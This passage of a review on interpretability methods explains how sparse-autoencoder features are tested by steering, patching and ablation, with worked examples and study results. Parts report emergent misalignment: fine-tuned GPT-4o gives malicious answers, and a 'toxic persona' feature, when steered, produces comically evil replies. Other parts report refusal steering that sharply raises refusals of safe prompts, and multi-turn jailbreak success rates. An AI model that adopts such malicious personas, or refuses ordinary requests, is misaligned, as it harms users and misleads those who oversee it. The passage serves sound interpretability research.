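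Steering and clamping test whether adding the feature is enough to produce the effect. A researcher might add the boats feature while the model processes a prompt about gardening, where the feature is normally inactive, and see whether the model starts to mention harbours. If it does, the direction can cause the model to mention harbours, but the model may never use it that way on ordinary text.

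Patching can test necessity, by replacing the feature's value on the ferry sentence with its value on the lorry sentence, or sufficiency, by doing the reverse. The feature takes both values on real text, although the combination of the patched value with the other activations may be new to the model.

A sweep repeats the edit at several strengths. In this invented example, two features are inactive on the prompt, and their activations never exceed 3 on ordinary text. The table gives the probability of "harbour" at each steering coefficient.

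| Steering coefficient | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Feature B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

A researcher who tried only a coefficient of 8 would find no difference between A and B. The sweep shows that A has an effect at strengths it normally reaches, while B has almost no effect until it is pushed beyond its normal range.

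Even the curve for A doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the feature to predict "harbour". To show that, a study would also have to observe that the feature is active on the prompts where the model makes this prediction, and find that removing it there lowers the probability of "harbour".

### Removing features from a circuit and a classifier

Marks and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning small sets of connected features that account for a behaviour. They trained SAEs on the outputs of Pythia-70M's components as well as on the residual stream, and treated each feature and each SAE error as a separate part of the model. They defined the effect of patching a part $a$ as

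$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $m$ is some measure of the output, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the value of $a$ on a second prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If $m$ is −3 on "The teacher" and rises to −1 when the researcher patches in a feature's value from "The teachers", the effect is 2.

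Marks and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients averaged along the path of the edit, and kept the parts with the largest estimates. They then tested each resulting circuit $C$ by mean-ablating everything outside it and computing

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every part ablated. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1. On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 parts were enough to account for most of the model's performance, whereas half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons, because each SAE error is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron.

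They also ran the opposite test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Removing only a few of the circuit's parts eliminated the model's performance on the task, whereas getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds. Together, the two tests gave evidence that the circuit was both necessary and sufficient for these sentences. Because the tests ablated features in sets, they don't show that each feature matters.

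They also used ablation to repair a classifier. The classifier, which they built on Pythia-70M, was meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely heavily on gender.

Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 features that influenced a profession classifier's answers. They examined the texts that most activated each feature and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set all 55 to zero.

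The table gives results on biographies balanced for profession and gender. "Agreement with gender" is how often the output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses).

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
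| 55 features ablated, chosen by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen by their effect on gender prediction | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The features chosen by judgement worked as well as those chosen with gender labels, and better for the worst group. This supports reading features to decide what they represent, but the researchers also used estimated effects to narrow the list to 67 features and ablation to help interpret each one. They also knew that gender was the confound, which someone repairing a real classifier might not know. The main comparisons don't include removing 55 of the 67 features at random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came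 from judging the features correctly.

### Golden Gate Claude

Steering became widely known through Templeton and colleagues' feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. This feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, and it also fired on pictures of the bridge and on descriptions in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. When they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The altered model became known as Golden Gate Claude.

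The experiment was a real test of the label, which could easily have failed to predict the result. Templeton and colleagues had based the label only on texts where the feature was active, then intervened on prompts where it was inactive. But they set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, so the result is weak evidence about what the feature does when someone merely mentions the bridge.

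Templeton and colleagues' study of a feature for errors in code separates the two kinds of evidence more clearly. The feature was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on divisions by zero and other faults. They concluded that the feature responded to a broad range of errors in code, and noted that none of this showed that it affected the model's behaviour.

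Templeton and colleagues then clamped the feature to three times its maximum activation on a correct program that adds 1 and 2. The model wrote an error message instead of the answer. When they clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum on a faulty version of the program, the model answered 3, as if the fault weren't there. With one more input marker at the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the program correctly, though they warned that this depended on details of the prompt. Since SAE activations are never negative, the negative clamp tests the direction more than the feature's ordinary activity.

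Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function to do the addition. Clamping it to five times its maximum activation made the model treat a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answer 3. There was also evidence that the model ordinarily uses this feature, since it was among the ten with the highest attributions when the model had to run a program that did involve addition.

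These are individual demonstrations, and Templeton and colleagues chose some of the features because they were easy to interpret. The demonstrations are strong evidence that some features found by reading texts have the expected effects, but they don't show how common such features are.

### Persona features and misaligned models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, screened far more features in this way. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

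Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then searched for features that might explain the change:

1. They recorded each feature's average activation on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activation had increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates.
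3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate, adding its decoder direction at every token with a fixed coefficient.
4. For the most effective features, they adjusted the coefficient so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.

The strongest feature was called the "toxic persona". The texts that activated it most strongly were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them less misaligned. The feature's change in activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

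Adding the feature's direction to the original model tests sufficiency. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models is a weaker test of necessity than ablation, because subtraction also changes activations at tokens where the feature is inactive and can push the activation vector well past the point where the feature would be zero.

The observational ranking narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000, but it was a poor guide to which of those would steer best. The toxic persona feature ranked 10th by increase in activation, and the other nine features in the final set ranked between 31st and 573rd.

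Another of their results makes it less likely that any single feature explains the misalignment. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no mixture matched the effect of any one feature. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning amplifies personas the model learned earlier. They call this explanation plausible and say that their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour is limited.

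*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steered Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in a similar way. Only 20% of the candidate features produced misalignment, and a feature's rank by change in activation did not correlate with its effect in steering. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a feature labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time while the model stayed coherent, compared with a highest rate of 35% after fine-tuning. When steering produces much more of a behaviour than fine-tuning did, it is good evidence that the direction can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning worked through that direction at that strength.

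### Measuring effects without a judge

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as "misaligned" when GPT-4o scored it above a threshold on a written rubric. A different rubric could have changed the results. Qi and Earls (2026) avoided this problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States* by studying a network whose output determines physical quantities.

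A neural quantum state is a network that represents the state of many quantum particles. Qi and Earls used one whose input was a configuration of magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, and whose output gave the probability of finding the system in that configuration, along with a phase. They trained the network only to minimize the system's energy. In their main example, a chain of 40 spins, they sampled 20,000 configurations from the network and trained an SAE with 256 features on its last layer.

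One feature's average activation over the chain had a correlation of 0.99 with the chain's magnetization (the average direction of its spins). In a system with a weaker external field, another feature had a correlation of −0.97 with a measure of how well spins half a chain apart agree. In an untrained network, the highest correlation with magnetization was 0.16, so the strong correlations came from training.

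Qi and Earls then multiplied the chosen feature's activation by a factor $\alpha$ and left the other features alone. To measure the result, they reweighted the configurations they had already sampled. If $p$ is the original probability of configuration $\sigma$ and $\tilde p$ is its probability after the edit, the new average of a quantity $O$ is

$$\langle O \rangle = \frac{\sum_\sigma w(\sigma)\,O(\sigma)}{\sum_\sigma w(\sigma)}, \qquad w(\sigma) = \frac{\tilde p(\sigma)}{p(\sigma)}$$

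Suppose four sampled configurations have magnetizations of 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the edit gives them weights of 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8. The average magnetization rises from 0 to (1.2 − 0.8)/4 = 0.1. The method becomes unreliable if a few configurations receive most of the weight. Qi and Earls checked for this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is 3.9 out of 4 in this example. In their two main steering experiments, it stayed above 90% of the full sample.

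Both quantities changed smoothly and in one direction as $\alpha$ increased. The agreement between distant spins fell, consistent with the negative correlation. The edits barely changed the probabilities of most configurations, so this dose–response evidence comes from much closer to the network's normal operation than evidence from a clamp at ten times the maximum. A feature in a two-dimensional magnet gave a similar result.

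The edited vector passed through the SAE's decoder, whose output omits the reconstruction error. The error was missing at every value of $\alpha$, so its absence cannot explain why the magnetization changed with $\alpha$.

Qi and Earls also report that the energy changed by less than 0.02%, and take this as a sign that the edit affected only its target. This evidence is less persuasive, because training had already brought the energy close to its minimum, where small changes to the state barely affect it. They describe no comparison with rescaling other features, which might have changed the energy just as little.

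The choice of layer also made an effect likely. After the last layer, the network only multiplies the activation vector by fixed weights and converts the results into probabilities and phases. A feature there will affect the probabilities unless those weights cancel out its direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the size and direction of the effects, but it couldn't show whether later layers would use such a feature, because there are none.

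### Comparing SAE features with known variables

Steering experiments rarely have a right answer to check against. Nobody knows exactly what Claude should say when its Golden Gate Bridge feature is amplified, so researchers count any output about the bridge as a success. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose a task where they could determine what a correct edit would do.

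The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out in some detail how GPT-2 Small does this. Three variables matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues made a supervised feature for each value of each variable by averaging activations. For Mary as the name that appears once, with $a$ as a component's activation vector, the feature is

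$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{the name is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted $u_{\text{Mary}}$ from the activation and added $u_{\text{Anna}}$. In a separate patching experiment, they replaced the activation with the one from a sentence containing "When Anna and John went to the store". Their score, edit accuracy, is the share of edits for which the model predicts the same next token as it does after patching.

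For a fair comparison, SAE edits were also limited to removing one feature and adding one. Makelov and colleagues chose these features in two ways. One method picked the features that brought the activation closest to its value in the target sentence. The other used F1 scores to pick the features whose activity best matched the name, so it depended on what the features respond to.

An edit can score well by overwriting everything. If an SAE had one feature for each complete combination of names and order, swapping two features would replace the whole activation, and the high score would say nothing about whether the SAE separates the variables. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the reconstruction each removed feature accounted for:

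$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{z_i d_i \cdot (\hat{a} - b_{\text{dec}})}{\|\hat{a} - b_{\text{dec}}\|^2}$$

The weights of all active features add up to 1. On "ferry" in the earlier example, the boats feature contributes (1.6, 1.2, 0) to a reconstruction of (1.9, 1.2, 0.4), so its weight is 4.48/5.21, or 0.86. Ablating it would remove most of the reconstruction, so a large effect on the output would be less surprising than it first appears.

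Standard SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised features. Two newer designs, especially TopK, came close to the supervised features, mainly when Makelov and colleagues chose SAE features by closeness to the target. Choosing features by what they respond to worked less well. SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse, so the method for choosing edits does not by itself explain the better results.

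They also tested whether the reconstruction as a whole keeps the information the task needs. The unaltered model's log-probability for the correct name is about 3.3 higher than for the other name, so the correct name is about 27 times as likely. To test sufficiency, they replaced activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of this gap remained. To test necessity, they replaced each activation with the average activation plus the SAE's error and measured how much of the gap disappeared. Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on both tests, but those trained on general text did not.

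The benchmark depends on knowing the right variables in advance and on sentences that all follow one template. The SAEs that came close to the supervised features were also trained only on sentences like these, whereas most SAEs that researchers use for steering were trained on general text.

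## How interventions mislead

An intervention can give a false positive, in which the edit changes the model's behaviour even though the model doesn't normally use the feature for that behaviour. It can also give a false negative, in which the edit changes nothing even though the model does use the feature. Researchers may also misdescribe a real effect, usually after trying only one strength or one kind of prompt. Most studies have no known right answer to compare with, so researchers need other ways to catch these errors.

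### Pushes that change the output in any direction

Steering adds a vector to the model's activation vector, and a long enough vector will change the output whichever way it points. Suppose the added vector is perpendicular to the activation vector and $r$ times as long. Relative to the original activation vector, the result has

$$\text{length} = \sqrt{1+r^2}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

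With $r$ = 0.1, the vector becomes 0.5% longer and its cosine with the original is 0.995. With $r$ = 1.2, it becomes 56% longer and the cosine falls to 0.64. The later layers then receive a vector unlike any they get from ordinary text, so their response is poor evidence of how they normally use the feature.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured almost exactly these values (1.57 and 0.64) when they steered the small model Qwen3-1.7B with a coefficient of −1,000. They had scaled every direction to a length of 1, so the size of the coefficient was the length of the push. When they steered with a feature labeled "metaphysical questions" at a coefficient of 1,000, 88.9% of the outputs became word loops or strings of unrelated tokens. The share of outputs containing words such as "consciousness" fell from 48.6% to 1.4%, which could be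 mistaken for evidence that amplifying the feature suppresses philosophy.

The standard control for this is to steer with random directions of the same length. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used it in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant voice, the personas it plays and the characters in its stories. They steered with each feature at plus and minus twice its peak activation, on 12 prompts of three types, and had a language model judge describe the most coherent change. They grouped the outputs by prompt type and steering sign, which gave six groups. A feature passed if the judge found the effect in at least 10 of the 12 outputs in two or more groups.

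Danilov and colleagues then ran the same test on 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 passed, respectively. A judge asked for the most coherent change will often find one. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special, much as a clear pattern in a direction's top texts was in the BERT study.

The features and the random directions did differ in the kind of effect they had. Among those that passed, 69% to 85% of the random directions at each layer had effects too weak or inconsistent to categorize, compared with 21% to 26% of the features. Fifteen features made a persona or a story sound like the assistant, and none of the random directions did. But this second comparison is informative only at the earliest layer, where 8 of the 108 passing features had the effect. At the same rate, 36 random directions would have included two or three cases. At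 the last layer, only 2 of 196 features had the effect, so the expected number among 20 random directions is about 0.2.

### A patch through an idle direction

Patching should be safer than steering, because the new value comes from a real prompt. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a single direction can also give a false positive. To patch from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher computes

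$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

Suppose one component of a model outputs a vector with two entries, which is (1, 0) on the ferry sentence and (−1, 0) on the lorry sentence. The later layers ignore the first entry and add the second to the score for "harbour". The second entry is zero on both sentences, so this component contributes nothing to the prediction, and the model must get "harbour" from somewhere else. The table shows what happens when we patch from the ferry sentence into the lorry sentence.

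| What we patch | Patched vector | Change in the score for "harbour" |
|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal direction combines two entries. The first differs between the sentences but has no effect, while the second could have an effect but is the same in both sentences. Patching along this direction changes the second entry because the first one differs. A researcher who tried only this direction would wrongly conclude that the component passes information about which vehicle is in the sentence to the rest of the model.

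Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. Patching along one direction in a layer of neurons changed the model's answer as if the direction encoded the order of the names, although earlier researchers had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues had used gradient descent to search for a direction whose patch had the desired effect. Such a search is likely to find diagonal directions if they exist.

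Researchers can check by patching the whole component, as in the last row of the table, or by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patching again. In the example, the removal leaves (0, 1), which has no effect.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this an illusion. We could also split the component's vector into parts along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). On the ferry sentence, the first part adds 0.5 to the score for "harbour" and the second subtracts 0.5. Described this way, the component carries information about the vehicle in two parts that cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but find it implausible, because their results suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every neuron layer between two components that pass a feature along.

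In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes explanations that seem intuitive and desirable. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The whole-component patch avoids much of this dispute because it directly tests whether the way the component differs between the two prompts affects the answer.

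SAE features should be less prone to this problem than directions found by gradient descent, because SAE training doesn't search for effects on the output. But a researcher who tests thousands of features and keeps the one with the largest effect is doing such a search. A feature's encoder and decoder directions can also differ, so the feature may respond to one direction in the activation vector and add another.

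### Ablations that change nothing

False negatives often come from redundancy. Suppose the boats feature and a sea feature both have an activation of 2 on the ferry sentence, and a later layer adds their sum, capped at 2, to the score for "harbour". Ablating either feature leaves the score unchanged, while ablating both lowers it by 2. Someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Attribution would give the same wrong answer, because small changes to either activation don't change the score, so the gradient is zero.

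Later layers can also compensate for an edit, an effect researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that ablating one component of a language model can activate later components that are normally dormant. Suppose the boats feature adds 2 to the score for "harbour", and a backup component adds 1.5 whenever the boats feature is off. Ablating the feature then lowers the score by only 0.5. This is the correct net effect of removing the feature, but it understates the feature's contribution to the original run, which was 2. To measure that contribution, a researcher can hold the later components at their values from the unedited run.

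Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation because, in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They give no figures for this check. They suggest that several SAE features may share one representation, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model may also have the same information at several tokens, and recover from one token what the researcher removed at another.

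This kind of redundancy is plausible. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how many SAE features a probe needs to detect a concept such as past tense or positive sentiment. The benefit of adding features began to shrink only after about ten.

If steering with a feature produces a behaviour but ablating the feature doesn't remove it, the feature may be redundant, with other features compensating for its loss. Or the model may never use the feature for that behaviour, in which case the steering result was a false positive. To tell these apart, a researcher can ablate the suspected group of features together and compare the result with ablating an equally large group of other features. In the earlier experiment on made-up labels, ablating the suspected group did far more damage than ablating the comparison group.

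### Three features suppressed together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a similar test by steering three features of Qwen3-1.7B, whose labels described philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers (such as "I don't have personal thoughts") and wonder. Their prompts were three questions about the model's own interests and three practical prompts, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe.

Subtracting any one of the three directions with a coefficient of 500 left the answers to the practical prompts intact. When the researchers subtracted all three at once, some answers kept the layout of a recipe or set of instructions but filled it with invented words and codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

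Subtracting three directions is also a larger push than subtracting one, so the fair comparison is with other pushes of about the same size.

| Edit | Length of the push | Completions with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 955 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
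| Five other sets of three features | about 950 | 0 of 360 |

So the size of the intervention doesn't explain the codes. If anything, the count of six for random directions is too high, because three of them were ordinary phrases such as "fiscal year (FY)".

But the other edits also damaged the text. An automatic check for broken text flagged 4.2% of completions for the original three features, 8.5% for random directions, and 8.3% to 54.2% for the other sets of features. The result therefore supports the narrow claim that suppressing these three features causes an unusual kind of damage. It also shows that a random direction can be too lenient a control, since most sets of real features broke more text than random directions did. A good study would use both random directions and other real features as controls.

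The seven completions also came from only three prompts, four of the completions were for the soup recipe, and 12 completions of one prompt are not 12 independent tests. The result carried over only partly to Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, subtracting three features made 5 of 24 practical answers degenerate (20.8%), an equally large push on one feature made 3 of 24 degenerate (12.5%), and random directions made none degenerate. This supports the view that feature directions do more damage than random ones, but not that the three features have a special joint role.

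### A label that fits at only one strength

The same study includes an example of a wrong description. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the model with the self-disclaimer feature as it answered eight questions about its identity, such as whether it is sentient, and generated 96 completions at each steering strength.

| Steering coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
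| Contain a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Flagged as broken by the usual check | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Varied wording with no repeated five-word phrase | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature lowered the rate of disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% and then to 0%, which should not have happened if the feature simply produced disclaimers. At a coefficient of 500, the model began to write in a contemplative voice ("I am deep in contemplation and introspection"). A researcher who only subtracted the feature would have seen disclaimers almost disappear and taken this as confirmation of the label.

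Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the texts on which the feature is normally active, but not what its direction does at other strengths. Their evidence from Qwen is weak, however, because the drop to 0% is partly due to the output breaking down. At a strength of 500, only 12 of the 96 completions had varied wording and no repeated phrases, and at 1,000 the contemplative text was repetitive.

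A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gives a cleaner example. Subtracting it with a coefficient of 200 made the model speak as "we" in every completion, up from 5.6%. The words were nearly as varied as before (0.98), and 88.9% of completions met the stricter standard in the table's last row. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, so completions that used "we" often still included them.

Nobody knows how common such features are. An automatic search through 50 Qwen features found no further convincing case, but it had little chance of finding one because the interventions strong enough to change Qwen's style also had its text starting to break down.

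### Broken text that passes the checks

The usual check found nothing wrong at a coefficient of 500 because it looks for only three faults. It flags a completion that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats the same word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times in a row. Consider this invented completion:

"I think about the sea and I think about the sea and I think about the sea"

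The steered answer is long enough to pass the length check, and it doesn't repeat any word or character back to back often enough to be flagged. But it has only 6 different words out of 17, a ratio of 0.35. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added this ratio to their checks. They compared it with the ratio for unsteered answers to the same prompts, because a recipe naturally repeats more words than an essay.

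Another common check is how surprising the text is to the unsteered model, measured by the average negative log-probability per token. This turned out to favour broken text, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a coherent change of style. One feature made the model produce strings of words separated by commas, which were only 1.3 times as surprising as its normal text, while the contemplative text was 6.8 times as surprising. A rule rejecting anything above twice the normal level would keep the strings of words and discard the contemplative text.

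Neither measure has been calibrated against human readers, so it is still worth reading a sample of outputs at every strength.

### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Testing a feature on too few kinds of text can also leave a wrong label uncorrected. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main claims of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded with some features. One feature was active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and intervening on it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

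Another feature, in a later layer, was labeled "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". To test whether this affected the output, Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model mentioned a coffin, but with the feature clamped to a negative value, it used words like "casket" instead. The feature evidently affected words starting with "coff". A test that used only café prompts would probably have confirmed the wrong label, because suppressing "coff" also suppresses "coffee".

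A similar problem arose in the same study with a feature labelled as referring to hazards and influential experiences. The feature was also active on the word "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it affected answers on both subjects. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic text, while steering late layers tended to have little effect. The useful coefficient varied by feature, with examples ranging from 2 to 20 in magnitude.

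These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often labels fail. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on the method for safety. That seems fair for safety uses, though a researcher studying one feature can test its label on more varied text and correct it.

### Effects beyond the target

An edit can do what the researcher intended and still change other things. *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Anthropic, tested how 29 features affect social bias. Amplifying a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered the model's score on a social bias benchmark. But the study also found off-target effects, and some features whose effects didn't match the contexts in which they were active.

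Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, held up reasonably well at steering coefficients between −5 and 5, a range the original study called a "sweet spot". Ronge and colleagues object that this doesn't show that steering works within that range, since steering a feature that had no effect would also leave accuracy unchanged. A capability score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of the intended effect at the same coefficient.

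O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) reported both in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests more often. They collected the features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tested candidates by clamping them to 12, and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals. The table shows its effects on refusals, measured with the Wild Guard benchmark, and on school mathematics problems, measured with GSM8K.

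| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the intervention strength from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by about 5 percentage points, but it also increased refusals of safe prompts by 28 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 23 points. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower accuracy.

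O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be more entangled with general abilities than researchers had thought. But clamping a feature to a high value at every token also pushes the model off-distribution, which might lower accuracy whatever the feature does. Their comparisons with a safety prompt and an attention-steering method don't show which explanation is right. Clamping a random feature to a comparable strength would help distinguish them.

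Mueller and colleagues measured this kind of entanglement directly. They generated simple sentences with known values for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Observational measures suggested that most features were sensitive to only one concept. They then used attribution to find the best feature for each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the model's last layer to see which concepts changed. Their selectivity score is

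$$S = \frac{|\text{change in the target}|}{\sum |\text{change in each value of the other concepts}|}$$

where the changes are in log-probability. If steering towards past tense changes the target by 2, positive sentiment by 1 and the subject "science" by 3, and nothing else changes, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, SAE type and training data, and 0.62 in the other. Some individual features did much better, with scores above 1. The sum covers many concept values, so a score of 0.25 can come from many small side effects.

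Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features hardly interacted. But each feature may still change several concepts even when their effects add up. The experiment is limited because its sentences came from a simple grammar, the steering was strong, and the probes measured the model's internal state, not its output. Still, it shows that good observational scores don't guarantee a selective edit.

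### What a sound intervention needs

To claim that the boats feature raises the probability of "harbour", a researcher first needs matched controls. For steering, these are random directions and unrelated SAE features, added at the same tokens and scaled to the same length. For ablation, they are features with similar activations on the same prompts. If the controls raise the probability of "harbour" as much as the boats feature does, the result is a false positive.

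The researcher should also try several coefficients in both directions, starting within the feature's normal range, and check the quality of the text at each one. An effect that appears only when the text is breaking down shouldn't count. If ablation has no effect, the researcher should next ablate the boats feature together with likely substitutes, such as the sea feature.

The prompts for the final test should differ from those used to choose the feature and the coefficient. O'Brien and colleagues chose their feature and clamp values using 250 questions from Wild Guard, so their Wild Guard results may be somewhat too favourable. Their tests on multi-turn attempts to get round the model's refusals are better evidence, because they didn't use those attempts to choose the feature. The final test should also include prompts, such as the funeral sentence, for which the feature's label and a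 rival explanation predict different results.

Off-target measures should include things the edit has no obvious reason to affect, such as mathematics or the tone of a recipe, as well as close neighbours of the target. For the boats feature, the researcher could check whether steering also makes "station" more likely after a sentence about a train. If it does, the feature may promote transport words in general.

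Finally, researchers should report the effect on each prompt as well as the average, because opposite effects can cancel out. The table shows invented changes in the log-probability of "harbour" on four prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats feature | +1.2 | +0.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random direction | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

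On average, the feature has no more effect than a random direction. The separate results for each prompt show a large effect whose sign varies, so the researcher can look for what the first two prompts have in common.

An average improvement can also hide a worse result on one topic. O'Brien and colleagues tested multi-turn attacks on five topics, and clamping the refusal feature to 10 cut the average success rate from 55.9% to 42.7%. But on the "Pay" topic, the rate rose from 23.7% to 27.5%. That rise is small enough to be chance, and clamping the feature to 12 lowered the rate to 17.4%. Someone deciding whether to use the feature as a safeguard would still want to rerun that topic before relying on the average.

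## Studies that test the same features by observation and by intervention

Several research groups have recorded what features respond to, then changed the same features and measured the effect. In these studies, observation did not reliably predict which features would make a model write about a concept or correct a wrong answer. It was better at predicting how hard a feature is to steer and how far its effects spread, though it could only rank features roughly.

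### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features that detect a concept can also make a model write about it. For example, if a feature is active almost only on texts about boats, we might expect adding its direction to make the model write about boats. The researchers took the labels of 500 SAE features at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and had a language model write texts with and without each labelled concept.

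For detection, they checked whether a method gave higher scores to texts that contained the concept. Some of the other texts were deliberately confusing. For "river banks", one might be about banks that lend money. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

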